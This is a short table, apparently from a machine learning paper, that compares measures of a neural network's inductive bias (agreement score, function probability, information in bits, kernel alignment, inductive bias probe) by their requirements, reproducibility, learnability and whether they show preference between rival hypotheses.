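### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What it needs | Reproducible? | Learnable? | Preferred? |
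|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement score | At least two trained networks and unlabelled test inputs | Yes | Only sets an upper limit on accuracy | Not directly |
| Function probability | 10,000 to a million trained networks and a small test set | Yes | Yes, using the hypothesis's own test labels | Yes, if the training data fit both rivals |
| Information in bits | A sample of hypotheses that fit the training data, test labels and a fitted error curve | No | Yes | Yes, if calculated for both rivals on the same ambiguous training set |
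| Kernel alignment | A kernel and the hypothesis's labels, but no trained networks | No | Yes for kernel regression, roughly for very wide networks | Yes for kernel regression, if the training data fit both rivals |
| Inductive bias probe | A pretrained model, many small datasets and a proposed description of the world | No | No | Yes, for the proposed description |
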